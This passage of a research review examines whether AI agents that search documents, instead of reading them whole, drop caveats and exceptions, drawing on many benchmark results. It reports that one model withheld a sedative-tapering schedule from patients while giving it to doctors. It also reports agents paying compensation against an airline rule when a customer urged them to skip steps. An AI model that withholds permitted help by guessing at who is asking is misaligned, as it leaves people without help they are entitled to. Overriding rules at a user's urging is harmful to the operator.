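Length can't explain what happened to the abstracts, but it seems to make other omissions worse. Chen and colleagues asked their questions with one notice in the prompt and then with several. GPT-4o's F1 score for conditions fell from 62.0 to 40.4. Its score also fell, from 57.8 to 24.0, on whether the applicant could get at least one award, which a model can answer by taking the notices one at a time. But its score rose from 60.1 to 76.9 on whether the applicant could get all of them, possibly because a single failed requirement is enough to make the answer no.

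Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer context, citing earlier findings that models underuse material in long inputs. That is plausible, but several notices also contain more conditions to list, and under exact matching one mistake makes the whole group count as wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from that of a bigger task.

Current models still do poorly on very long documents. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 39.8% of questions correctly and GPT-5.4 37.3% when given the document's text in a single prompt. On questions about rankings, differences between sets or whether a set was complete, no system got above 37%. Finding every caveat that applies to a case is a similar task, since the model has to keep looking after finding the first one.

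Giving the model less text didn't reliably help. GPT-5.4 rose to 44.0% with one retrieval pipeline but fell to 35.0% and 32.2% with two others. The pipeline that scored 35.0% recognised only 22.0% of the questions that the document couldn't answer, while several models with the full text recognised more than 78%. The researchers attribute this to partly relevant pages, which push a model to answer when the support is absent.

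Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model used all the relevant text. *DocScope* (2026) checked the evidence that models gave for their answers about long documents. Only 29% of GPT-5.4's correct answers came with a complete chain of evidence, and 19% came with completely unreliable evidence.

### Noticing what is absent

A model could catch its own omissions by comparing a draft answer with the source before sending it, but models have difficulty with this comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 score, 71.2, and no model scored above 40.0 on code changes.

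The same kind of test was much easier when the researchers added lines instead of removing them. Three models scored at least 86 on code and about 99 on poems. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of text to the others, which has nothing to work on when a line is deleted. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers marked where each line was missing, which supports this explanation, but a summary has no such markers.

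Document length and the position of the instructions also affected scores here, but the effects varied by kind of document. Scores fell clearly with length on poems and much less on the other two kinds. Moving the instructions from before the text to after it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems from 78.8 to 66.1 but barely changed its score on code.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a setting closer to caveats. It tested models as checkers of clinical notes, giving them the full transcript of a consultation and a note based on it. Some notes lacked one fact from the transcript, and others had one fact added or altered. The study measured how often the checker scored the faulty note below a clean copy, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight versions of the checker, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added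 or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several checks didn't fix this. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, because each check was then for something specific. But even the more sensitive version flagged only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, along with 6.2% of the clean ones.

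More capable models may not be much better at noticing omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers with some items missing. A frontier model was more willing than small models to add items, but the researchers couldn't distinguish its detection rate from its false-alarm rate. However, the models had to think of the missing items themselves, which is harder than finding them in a document.

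*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models can recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. A model could notice that Ann hasn't mentioned her husband's other relatives and tell her "yes" anyway.

### Leaving things out because of who is asking

A model can also leave information out because of who is asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on clinical cases written in two versions, one as a patient's question and one as a doctor's, with no document to read. In one case, someone who takes the sedative alprazolam every day has ten days' supply left and no doctor to prescribe more. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly had the information needed to help, since it gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five of its answers to the doctor, but it gave no schedule in any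 of its five answers to the patient.

Gringras also listed what a good answer to each case should contain. For items likely to conflict with a model's safety training, such as the dosing schedule, five of the models included 82.0% when a doctor asked and 68.9% when a patient did. There was almost no difference for the other items. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, including its own. When Gemini 3 Flash graded them, it also found that the models left out more for patients, but the difference was almost zero for Claude and large for Llama 4.

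This kind of omission may affect caveats less than it affects instructions. All of Claude's answers to the patient warned that stopping the drug suddenly is dangerous. Still, a study that compares searching with full reading should word the question the same way in both conditions. Otherwise, a difference in how the model treats the asker could be mistaken for an effect of searching.

### How large the loss is

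Fox and colleagues describe a companion study that provides the most direct evidence from products in use. It ran 142 consultations through three commercial tools that write clinical notes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure, and the most common failures were missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. In three earlier human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. These tools had the whole consultation. However, the figures count faulty notes and errors, so they don't measure the share of important facts that the tools left out.

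Reporting loss varies widely with the model and the task. Given the same 80 medical abstracts and the same instruction to avoid inaccuracies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralised 10% of them and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised 91%. When Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the relevant sections, its F1 score for conditions was 84.5 on questions with at most one condition and 31.6 on questions with three or more. Part of that gap arises because the correct list of conditions was often empty for the first group.

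Most of these rates come from models that their developers have since replaced, and current models may well leave out less. But the differences between models and tasks are many times larger than the 6.4-point gap between searching and reading whole pages in Lin and colleagues' test, so a full-text baseline has to use the same model and documents as the search test it is compared with.

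## Experiments that compare searching with full reading

The strongest evidence that agents can safely search documents instead of reading them in full comes from Belcak and colleagues, who gave two models the same questions with the documents either in the prompt or in files to search. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on six of the seven sets of questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on all seven. But the scores measure only the models' answers, not whether they missed caveats or warnings in the documents.

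### Selective reading against full input

The searching models read the files with shell commands such as grep and head. Whenever the context neared a limit of 16,000 to 48,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary of its progress, and the software started a new conversation from that summary. The table gives scores out of 100 for full input and then for searching, at the lowest limit the researchers tried on each set.

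| Test | Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 503 multiple-choice questions on documents, dialogues and code | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
| LOONG | 1,600 questions across several financial reports, legal cases or papers | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 100 questions that combine real-world documents | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 125 searches for a sentence hidden in unrelated essays | 60.0 → 100.0 | 80.0 → 100.0 |
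| RULER | Thirteen artificial tasks, such as finding several hidden items | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | 192 texts with 32 scattered numbers (share with all 32 right) | 65.1 → 81.2 | 76.6 → 81.2 |
| BABILong | 550 questions on short facts scattered through books | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 |

Across all the limits, searching changed the scores by between -0.4 and +40.0 points for Claude and between +1.0 and +30.9 for GPT.

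Belcak and colleagues told the agents to read only what they needed and to search for whatever each answer option depended on. They also gave them a command that suggests other search terms, which helps when a document and a question use different words.

The agents retrieved only a small part of the text. On LOONG, the full documents totaled 272 million tokens across all questions. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol received 23.5 million tokens of new input. That figure includes its instructions and summaries, so it retrieved at most about 9% of the text. Claude retrieved at most about 20%. Both models still scored higher than when given the full documents. The agents' conversations were only slightly longer for longer documents, so they probably retrieved the smallest share of the longest ones.

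### How full the full input was

Claude Opus 4.5 can't have received the full text in some of these tests, because its window holds 200,000 tokens and every RULER input is 256,000 or 500,000 tokens long. The longest inputs are about 500,000 tokens in Needle in a Haystack and about 1 million in BABILong. Claude made its three largest gains on these sets. GPT-5.6 Sol has a large enough window, but it took in 176.9 million tokens on RULER, almost the same as Claude's 175.5 million, so it probably received no more of the text than Claude did. Part of the gain on these sets may therefore come from text missing from the prompt.

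On LongBench v2, the only set on which Claude did worse, the baseline models seem to have read selectively too. The baseline runs took in only about 35,000 tokens of new input per question for Claude and 18,000 for GPT, while *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts the average LongBench input at 188,000 tokens. The main difference may therefore be that the baseline models never had to summarise their progress.

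That leaves LOONG, AA-LCR and Counting-Stars, whose inputs average about 170,000, 100,000 and 50,000 tokens, so most inputs should fit in either window. Searching raised Claude's scores on these sets by 9 to 19 points and GPT's by 1 to 5. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. On LOONG, Claude wrote about 200 tokens per question when given the full input and more than 3,000 when it searched. GPT's output rose from about 60 tokens to more than 3,800. A fairer test would let the model reason at the same length in both conditions.

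Cao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on LongBench v2. GPT-5 answered 200 of the questions with the text in its context, then again as an agent in Codex with the text in a file. When an input was longer than 200,000 tokens, the full-text model read all of it in overlapping windows of that size and combined its answers. The full-text model got 61.0% right and the agent got 61.5%, a difference of one question, so searching did not measurably reduce accuracy for this model on these questions. The agent read little of the text and cost 13 cents per question, compared with 43 cents for full reading.

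GPT-5 did clearly better as an agent than with the full text on Oolong, a test that asks about patterns across a whole document. It scored 71.8 and 33.7 on the test's two parts as an agent, compared with 59.2 and 22.5 with the full text. But the agent mostly wrote programs that went through the text and printed a result, which is neither search-first reading nor full reading. In one run, it had to find the user with the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences, and it wrote a program that looked for words such as "no", "not" and "never". A program like this can cover every line, but it only finds patterns that the agent thought of.

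Cao and colleagues also report large gains on BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of 100,000 web documents, where the agent scored 88.5% and the "full context" model scored 20.0%. This result doesn't compare searching with full reading, because the collection was far too large for the model's context window and the researchers filled the window with 100,000 tokens of randomly chosen documents. They did the same for Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions about Wikipedia, where the scores were 56.0% and 27.0%.

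### Comparisons between kinds of search

Other studies compare one kind of search with another. They show how much an agent's success depends on its tools, but they have no full-reading condition, so they can't measure how much worse agents do when they search instead of reading in full.

*Is Grep All You Need?* used 116 questions about long chat histories, each with 39 to 66 sessions. The researchers kept the questions, chats and grading the same and changed the search method, the harness and how results reached the model. When results went straight into the context, grep beat embedding search in all ten pairings of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. The harness mattered about as much. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in Chronos, the researchers' own harness, and 76.7% in Claude Code. Chronos also gave the model 15 passages from an embedding search before it ran any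 searches, so its grep runs relied on both methods.

The ranking of the two methods changed in a second experiment that included the same full chat histories, with embedding search ahead in five of nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 94.0%, more than 17 points above its score in the first experiment. Differences of a few points between search methods in this study are therefore weak evidence.

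An agent can also miss information because of how it receives search results. GPT-5.4's score with grep in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the software saved the results to a file that the agent had to open. If the agent didn't open the file, a caveat in it would be a retrieval loss, even though the search had matched it.

Adding irrelevant text had little effect on the accuracy of some searching agents. With grep in Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.3% when each history had five sessions and 89.7% with the full history. This is an advantage over full reading, where extra text can lower accuracy.

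*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) compared a keyword-searching agent with a single-pass RAG system that fetched five chunks of 300 tokens. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On five sets of documents, the agent averaged 91% of the RAG system's score for correct answers and 88% of its score for finding the relevant passages. The agent did better than RAG on a subset of FinanceBench, which has questions about company filings. Its average there was 30.4% or 32.7% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 24.2% for RAG.

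Answer scores can understate how much relevant text an agent misses. On the paper describing the Llama 2 model, the agent scored 0.61 for finding relevant passages and the RAG system scored 0.87, but their scores for correct answers were closer, at 0.58 and 0.67. The agent missed a good deal of relevant text that it didn't need for the answers. This isn't a general rule, because on a set of essays the agent trailed the RAG system by more on answers than on passages.

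### A report where the unit is far from the figure

*Beyond Top-K* is closer to the question about caveats because it measures how far a figure can be from a line needed to interpret it. The document is a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Some tables are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so a reader who assumes the wrong unit is off by a factor of 100. The unit appears in a header above the figures, at a median distance of 13 lines. The distance is more than about 26 lines for a tenth of the figures, and the maximum is 143.

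The researchers tested READ, an agent that can search for text, list a document's headings and open passages by line number. Its search tool returns two lines on either side of a match by default, and ten at most. A typical match doesn't include its unit, so the agent has to open more of the page.

Ordinary chunks have the same problem. When the researchers cut the report into 800-character chunks, 67% of the chunks with figures had no unit. To give the RAG systems a fair chance, they copied the nearest unit and year headers into each chunk. After that, almost all 2,000-character chunks with figures had a unit, but about 29% still had no year.

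All the systems used Gemini 2.5 Pro and answered the same 51 questions.

| System | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 58.8% | $0.058 |
| BM25, one search | 51.0% | $0.020 |
| Agent with embedding search | 27.5% | $0.050 |
| Embedding search, one search | 15.7% | $0.023 |

Embedding search improved to 35.3% when the researchers doubled the number of chunks it returned, but that was still well below READ. They couldn't tell whether READ performed better than BM25. On 22 questions, only one of the two systems was right, READ on 13 and BM25 on 9, and that difference could easily be chance. The study is good evidence against embedding search on this report, but it doesn't show that letting an agent search several times works better than a single word-based search.

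READ's agent often had to open a lot of text. One question was about the difference between the fiscal deficit and the revenue surplus, which are 47 lines apart. Embedding search returned only the surplus, and the model declined to answer. The agent ran several searches, opened passages of 86 and 98 lines, and calculated the right answer. Passages that long would also include most unit headers and many nearby caveats.

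READ gave 21 wrong answers, and in 17 of those cases it had already found the evidence. The whole report would fit in a million-token context window, and the researchers list a full-text system among those they compare, but they don't give its score. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost by searching this report instead of reading it in full.

### Why better tools can still miss text

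An extra search tool can make an agent explore less. On BrowseComp-Plus, Cao and colleagues' agent scored 88.5% with only its ordinary shell commands, 84.0% when they added embedding search and 78.5% when they added BM25. The average number of shell searches fell from 14.9 to 8.3 with embedding search and 9.8 with BM25. The researchers suspect that the agent relied on the new tool and stopped looking elsewhere, but they didn't test this directly.

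File layout also affected the agent's score. On 100 of the questions, it scored 89% when each document was a separate file and 83% when the whole collection was in one file. With separate files, it used seven times as many commands that extract a range of lines. The way someone organizes files can therefore affect how much surrounding text an agent reads, even with the same model and instructions.

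A tool can also make part of a document unreachable. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), one agent had a grep tool that returned only the names of matching files and a reading tool that returned only the first 8,000 characters of each. A search for a warning on page 10 could find the right file, but the agent couldn't read that far. The prompt also asked it to "be concise and factual", which gave it a reason to leave out qualifications it had read.

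### How a bare answer can get full marks

One AA-LCR question is to rank industries by their consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. The run mentioned earlier, in which one read returned 28 lines of a 657-line report, was on this question. The passage lists 12 formal actions against airlines and 4 against accommodation businesses. It also describes repeat offences in industries dominated by a few companies as a "key driver of these results" and attributes 10 breaches to a single broadcaster.

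That caveat matters to anyone who wants to know which industries treat their customers badly, because an industry can rank high when one company kept breaking the rules, even if most of its competitors didn't. But the question is only about the ranking, so a list of industries in the right order answers it completely, and the agent would gain nothing by adding the caveat.

In this run, the agent opened the passage containing the caveat, so omitting it would be a reporting loss. If the other 629 lines contained another caveat, such as one about how the authors counted the infringements, omitting that would probably be a retrieval loss. Neither omission would change the score. The exclusion of broadcasting does affect the score, but it is part of the question, so the agent didn't have to find it.

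The other tests have similar gaps:

| Test | What earns the mark | When a missing caveat costs marks |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | The right option | When the caveat changes which option is right |
| Natural Questions | An exact match with a short reference answer | When the caveat changes the short answer |
| Chat histories in *Is Grep All You Need?* | A yes from GPT-4o, which compares the answer with a reference | When the reference depends on the caveat |
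| Documents in Subramanian and colleagues | Factual agreement with a reference answer | When the reference includes the caveat |
| Financial report in *Beyond Top-K* | For figures, a value within 0.5% of the reference | When the caveat changes the figure, as a unit can |

Some scoring rules penalize caveats. Under exact matching, a correct name followed by a qualification doesn't match the reference answer. In *Beyond Top-K*, one of the answers that counted against READ was correct but heavily hedged. Tuning an agent on such scores could make it leave out more caveats.

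### How much loss the scores could hide

The AA-LCR results show how large a hidden loss could be. Suppose every question has one relevant caveat. Let $k_s$ be the share of correct answers that include it when the model searches, and $k_f$ the share with full input. Claude's scores were 84% and 65%, so searching produces fewer answers that are both correct and properly qualified if

$$0.84 \times k_s < 0.65 \times k_f, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{k_s}{k_f} < 0.77$$

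If Claude includes the caveat in 80% of its correct answers with full input, it has to include it in at least 62% of its correct answers when searching to produce more correct answers with the caveat. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% when searching and 82% with full input, so its break-even ratio is 0.99. Starting from the same 80%, it would need to include the caveat in 79% of its correct answers when searching, so even a small drop would cancel its gain. Belcak and colleagues didn't measure how often correct answers included the caveat, either with full input or when searching.

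Claude also did poorly with full reading, answering 35% of the AA-LCR questions incorrectly when all the documents were in its prompt. It probably overlooked some caveats that nobody had asked about, too. The results therefore show only that the model can improve its answers without keeping more caveats, not that searching loses more of them than full reading does.

Answers are also easier to search for than unexpected warnings, because the question tells the agent what to look for, and a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers.

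### Tests in which a qualification affects the score

A few of these tests include something close to a caveat. In one version of Counting-Stars, the text gives a wrong number and then corrects it, and the model has to report the corrected one. A correction limits an earlier statement much as an exception does. Across all versions of the test, searching raised the share of perfect answers for both models. But each correction is close to the number it replaces, so an agent that reads a few lines around a match will usually see both.

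Some questions about the chat histories are harder because the facts changed over time, and an agent that finds only the earlier message gives an outdated answer. With grep in Chronos, the five models got between 77.8% and 94.4% of these questions right. Because the later message can be in a different session, these questions better test whether an agent keeps looking after it finds a plausible answer. They don't test whether it finds warnings the user didn't ask for, because the user asks directly about the fact that changed.

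Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, tested agents on 150 clinical trial protocols with a median length of 122 pages. In one task, the answer consisted of caveats, since agents had to list every condition for taking part in a trial and every reason for exclusion. The reference lists contain 3,974 criteria, including 2,637 exclusions, and agents lost marks for any they omitted. Seven of the nine agents had F1 scores between 86.4 and 87.8.

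The agents usually found these criteria but often copied them incorrectly. Inaccurate copying was the main fault in 88% of the runs with errors. Across all the lists, the researchers found 308 altered numbers and 167 altered comparison signs. In one case, "at least 100 meters" became "more than 100 meters", which would exclude a patient who could walk exactly 100 meters. These errors are also reporting losses, because a caveat reported with the wrong threshold doesn't count as retained.

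This task was easier than most searches for caveats because the agents knew they needed the exclusions, and a trial's criteria were typically on about four pages. The researchers also asked for a trial's objectives and the measurements linked to them, which can be spread over the summary, the main text and the tables. In 26.7% of the runs with errors on that task, the error was a failure to find or cover the relevant text. The agents chose their own pages, so these results don't show whether full reading would have done better.

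The results on the trial protocols, RULER and LOONG suggest that agents can find many scattered items if the task specifies what kind of item to collect. An agent asked to list every warning in a manual might do well. But these experiments don't test whether an agent notices a warning that the user hasn't asked about. Such caveats affect scores more when an agent has to apply a company's rules to a customer's request, because missing an exception can lead it to take the wrong action.

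## Tasks where an exception in the rules decides the outcome

Suppose an airline compensates passengers for a cancelled flight only if it gave them less than 72 hours' notice. It cancels a flight five days ahead, and a passenger asks an agent for compensation. An agent that has seen the rule but not the time limit will pay, and a program can detect the error by checking the airline's records. The missing condition changes what the agent does here, whereas in ConditionalQA it lowered the score of an answer.

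These tests come closer to measuring whether agents miss caveats, because customers rarely mention the exception that applies to them and the agent has to look for it unprompted. An agent that never sees the exception can still pass a case where it doesn't apply, so some researchers write pairs of cases in which two customers make the same request but should get different outcomes.

The score doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent may never have retrieved the exception (a retrieval loss), or it may have retrieved it and acted against it (a reporting loss). It may also have made a mistake unrelated to exceptions.

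### A bank with its rules in 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer service at an invented bank. The bank's products, policies and procedures fill 698 short documents, about 195,000 tokens in total. In each of the 97 tasks, an agent chats with a customer, played by a language model, and uses tools to change the bank's records. The agent passes only if the records are exactly right at the end. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the agent has to find many of the tools in the documents before it can use them.

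In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze the cards in it. The agent must cancel the card instead of taking the obvious step of freezing it, because the rules for that type of card require this given the card's recent transactions.

Such a rule came up in a recorded run with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The customer had lost a wallet and had two debit cards from two checking accounts. The agent searched for "lost wallet debit card freeze lock replace" and, with the customer's agreement, froze both cards. Later, the customer was sure the wallet was gone and asked the agent to cancel and replace both cards. The agent then searched for the bank's account tiers. One account was in the entry tier, where customers must wait 48 hours after closing a card to order another. The agent cancelled both cards but ordered a replacement only for the other account.

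The customer had not mentioned tiers or waiting periods. An agent that searched only for how to replace a debit card could have found the right procedure and ordered two new cards. The documents average 279 tokens, and agents with a terminal had instructions to read matching documents in full. Agents in this test are therefore more likely to miss an exception by never opening the document that contains it than by not reading far enough down a page.

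Some exceptions matter only because of the order of the agent's actions. In another task, a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account and open a new savings account. The bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account on record. It also requires a checking account at least 14 days old to open savings, and if the agent closes the personal checking account before opening the new savings account, the customer's only remaining checking account is 12 days old. The two rules are in separate documents, and an agent that carries out the four requests in the order given breaks both.

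### Searching, reading everything and having the right documents

Shi and colleagues gave the agents embedding search, BM25 or a terminal where they could run grep and open files. In another condition, they put the documents each task required directly in the prompt. They also tested three models with the whole collection in the prompt. The table shows the share of tasks each model passed on a single try, with high reasoning effort, and the share of the required text it surfaced when it used the terminal.

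| Model | Whole collection in the prompt | Terminal search | Required documents supplied | Required text surfaced by terminal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.86% | 25.52% | 32.73% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 24.74% | 39.69% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 22.42% | 33.76% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.76% | 20.62% | 36.34% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.08% | 15.72% | 33.25% | 53.6% |

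The best result was 25.52% with search and 39.69% with the required documents, but these came from different models, so the 14-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of searching. The gap for the same model was 7.2 points for GPT-5.2, 15.0 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 17.5 for Gemini 3 Pro.

These gaps aren't search penalties, because the people who wrote the tasks had already picked out the required documents. A model that reads the whole collection has to find them itself. The fair comparison is therefore with the whole collection in the prompt, and all three models tested that way passed fewer tasks than when they searched. Measured by tasks passed instead of caveats retained, the search penalty was -13.7 points for GPT-5.2, -11.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and -4.6 for Gemini 3 Pro. With the whole collection, GPT-5.2 had every exception in its context but passed fewer than half as many tasks as when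 it searched.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5, which did better with a whole page than with search, but their pages averaged fewer than 1,400 tokens. Shi and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the other documents act as realistic noise. Irrelevant text hurt GPT-5.2 more than searching did. The model lost about 21 points when it had to work with the whole collection instead of only the required documents, compared with 7 when it had to search.

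The bank is invented, so models couldn't pass from memory. Without any documents, they passed about 2% of the tasks, and two of the 97 tasks only check that an agent doesn't make up missing information. The simulated customers were fairly reliable, as annotators found a serious mistake by the customer in 4 of 194 conversations.

The model made more difference than the type of search. Terminal search averaged 19.2% across all the settings tested, including GPT-5.2 without reasoning, while the other methods averaged about 17%. Terminal search's advantage came from recent models with high reasoning effort.

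Searching also made the results less consistent. When Claude Opus 4.5 had the required documents, it passed 26.8% of the tasks on all four tries, about two thirds of its single-try rate. With terminal search, it passed 9.3% on all four, a little over a third of its single-try rate. This may be because the agent finds an exception on some tries and misses it on others, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

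Newer models do much better. In *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the benchmark's maker, Sierra, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks when it could choose between BM25, embedding search and a shell. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a leaderboard for the same banking test, the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score there with 51.3%, while Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. These agents had to search, yet they outscored every model that was given the required documents in March. Neither source reports how the newer models score when they are given the documents, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better searching and how much from better use of the rules.

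Sierra's account of how the agents searched is some evidence that searching has improved. The weakest agents searched once at the start and relied on what they found, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer brought up something new. For instance, when a customer became frustrated, GPT-5.5 looked up the bank's rules for passing such customers to a human. It also needed fewer searches than GPT-5.2 (9.1 per task compared with 19.4) because its search terms were more precise. Searching again helps more with exceptions that depend on a change in the customer's situation than with exceptions that applied from the start and that nothing in the conversation hints at.

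### An airline's rules, stored and searched in six ways

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) holds the model constant and varies how it accesses the rules. One AI agent, the builder, reads a company's documents and creates a support agent, which then deals with customers using only what the builder has saved for it. A program checks each customer's ticket for the right final records, the actions the rules require and any they forbid.

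The largest of the three test settings is an invented airline with more than 10,000 documents and chats. Only a small fraction of them state the rules that decide tickets, and many of the others are drafts or out-of-date versions. Six models each built all six designs. Every support agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. No call to the model could exceed 12,000 tokens, so an agent couldn't load all the documents at once.

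The builder either kept the documents as they were or condensed them into notes, a graph of linked facts, or instructions. Index search here means keyword and embedding search over stored passages. The rules also changed over time, so the table groups tickets by whether the rules that applied to them were new, unchanged or changed.

| What the agent had | How it got at the rules | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
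|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | Index search | 47% | 41% | 34% |
| Original documents | Shell search | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Condensed notes | Index search | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Condensed notes | Shell search | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Condensed instructions | Loaded without searching | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Graph of facts | Graph queries | 59% | 53% | 55% |

Overall, agents with a shell passed 9 to 10 percentage points more tickets than agents with an index, on the original documents and on the notes. Devanathan and colleagues suggest this is because an agent with a shell can check a page's headings and look for words such as "draft" or "archived" before relying on it. Such a label is a caveat on the rest of the page, but index search returns passages without it.

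In one ticket, a passenger whose flight landed more than four hours late was owed $175 under the airline's current rule. An agent with an index of the original documents searched for the update that had set this amount, but still paid $200, a figure it took from a misleading page about "Phase 2" of the compensation scheme. Across all builders and stages, agents with an index of the original documents passed this ticket 7 times out of 36, while agents that searched condensed notes with a shell passed it 21 times.

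The comparison most relevant to this report's question is between condensed notes that the agent searched with a shell and condensed instructions that it loaded without searching. In several builds of the second design, separate model calls read every section of the reference material for each ticket, which is close to reading a shortened text in full. The two designs finished within a percentage point of each other, so searching did no measurable harm once a builder had cleaned up the rules. However, the builders wrote the text separately for each design and ran each combination only once, so they could have missed a difference of a few points.

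### Rules the agent lacked and rules it had

Devanathan and colleagues also sorted the failed checks by cause. When the agent searched an index of the original documents, they attributed nearly half of the failed checks to rules it hadn't retrieved. When the agent used a shell on the same documents, almost none of the failures had this cause, because every file was still on disk.

A language model checked the finished agent's files for each rule, and a failure counted as "unretrieved" only if the rule wasn't there, whatever the agent had searched for. This is still a retrieval loss, but it came from the way the builder stored the documents. If a rule was in the files but the agent never opened it, the failure counted as the support agent's own error.

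Agents that used a shell to search the original documents made the most errors in carrying out the rules. Even when the required rule was in their files, they failed about four tickets in ten, compared with about one in four for agents with condensed instructions. Devanathan and colleagues attribute this to piecing a rule together from many searches, which makes it easier to misread an exception or forget to ask the customer something. But some of those agents may never have read the exception, and the published counts don't separate those cases from the ones where an agent read the rule and misapplied it.

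The 72-hour limit on compensation comes from one of these tickets, in which the passenger asks the agent to "skip the usual steps and just process it". Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, always in the first reply. The rule was in the agent's files in 31 attempts, and the agent paid in 23 of those (74%). It also paid in four of the five attempts where the rule was missing. Having the rule on file made little difference, although five attempts without it are too few to say much.

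Only two designs produced agents that passed, the condensed instructions (four passes) and condensed notes searched with a shell (two). One of these agents worked out that the airline had given 119 hours' notice, and refused the payment. Devanathan and colleagues found that such refusals were concentrated in agents whose builders had written the conditions for a payment as a step-by-step checklist. In these designs, the time limit was part of the payment procedure, so the agent didn't have to think of looking for it.

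Outdated versions of the rules also lowered the pass rate, even when the agent had every rule it needed. On those tickets, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three when the agent also had six or more outdated versions. An agent can therefore retrieve the right exception and still follow the wrong one.

### Splitting a rule and deleting part of it

In a separate experiment, Devanathan and colleagues kept 67 tickets the same but changed the documents containing the rules for handling them. One version split the rules across several pages without changing their wording, and another deleted decisive clauses from two of the rules. Where a clause was missing, the right action was to leave the affected field alone or pass the ticket to a person.

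Deleting the clauses lowered pass rates by a median of 15 percentage points across the seven builders, far more than splitting the rules did. This is only partly reassuring about scattered exceptions, because the collection was small and the builders read every page before the support agents started work. Unlike an agent searching a manual, the support agents didn't have to find the scattered pieces in the original documents.

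The deletion is a more useful model of a search that misses a clause, because the agent lacks the clause either way. One deleted clause named the teams that handle exports of audit logs, which are records of who did what in a system. In 70 attempts at tickets that depended on this clause, agents passed 8 and sent 57 to a team called Eng Platform. All seven builders had written an owner into their agents, and at least one took the contact from a page about incidents.

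None of the builders treated the missing clause as a gap. The attempts that passed did so because the agent put off choosing a team, and one of those agents still had the wrong team in its notes. The documents listed the ownership as "pending", a stronger hint than an agent gets when a search misses an exception.

### Manuals with thousands of pages

*Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on professional work that follows far longer manuals. The first task was to turn a hospital's discharge summary into the full set of diagnosis codes. The coding manual has 120 pages of guidelines, a 1,304-page index and a 1,942-page list of codes. The second task was to calculate the offense level in a US federal criminal case, a number that helps set the sentencing range.

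Exceptions affect both tasks. If a hospital admits a patient for chemotherapy, the guidelines require the code for the chemotherapy visit to come before the one for the cancer. An agent that only looks up the cancer won't see that rule. In one of the sentencing cases, the manual groups the bank fraud and marijuana counts but treats the identity theft count separately, because that count carries a mandatory consecutive sentence.

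The study compared four ways of giving GPT-5 access to the manuals. Single-pass RAG retrieved passages once, while repeated retrieval let the model search again over several rounds. A browsing agent had tools for moving around the manuals, such as one that opens a particular section. The fourth method divided the work between several agents that used the same tools as the browsing agent.

| Method | Exact offense level (200 cases) | Average error in levels | Exact set of codes (1,000 cases) | Share of correct codes found |
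|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass RAG | 7.5% | 2.87 | 1% | 33% |
| Repeated retrieval | 11% | 2.80 | 1% | 37% |
| Browsing agent | 15.5% | 3.04 | 1% | 26.8% |
| Several agents | 14.5% | 2.34 | 0.7% | 27.4% |

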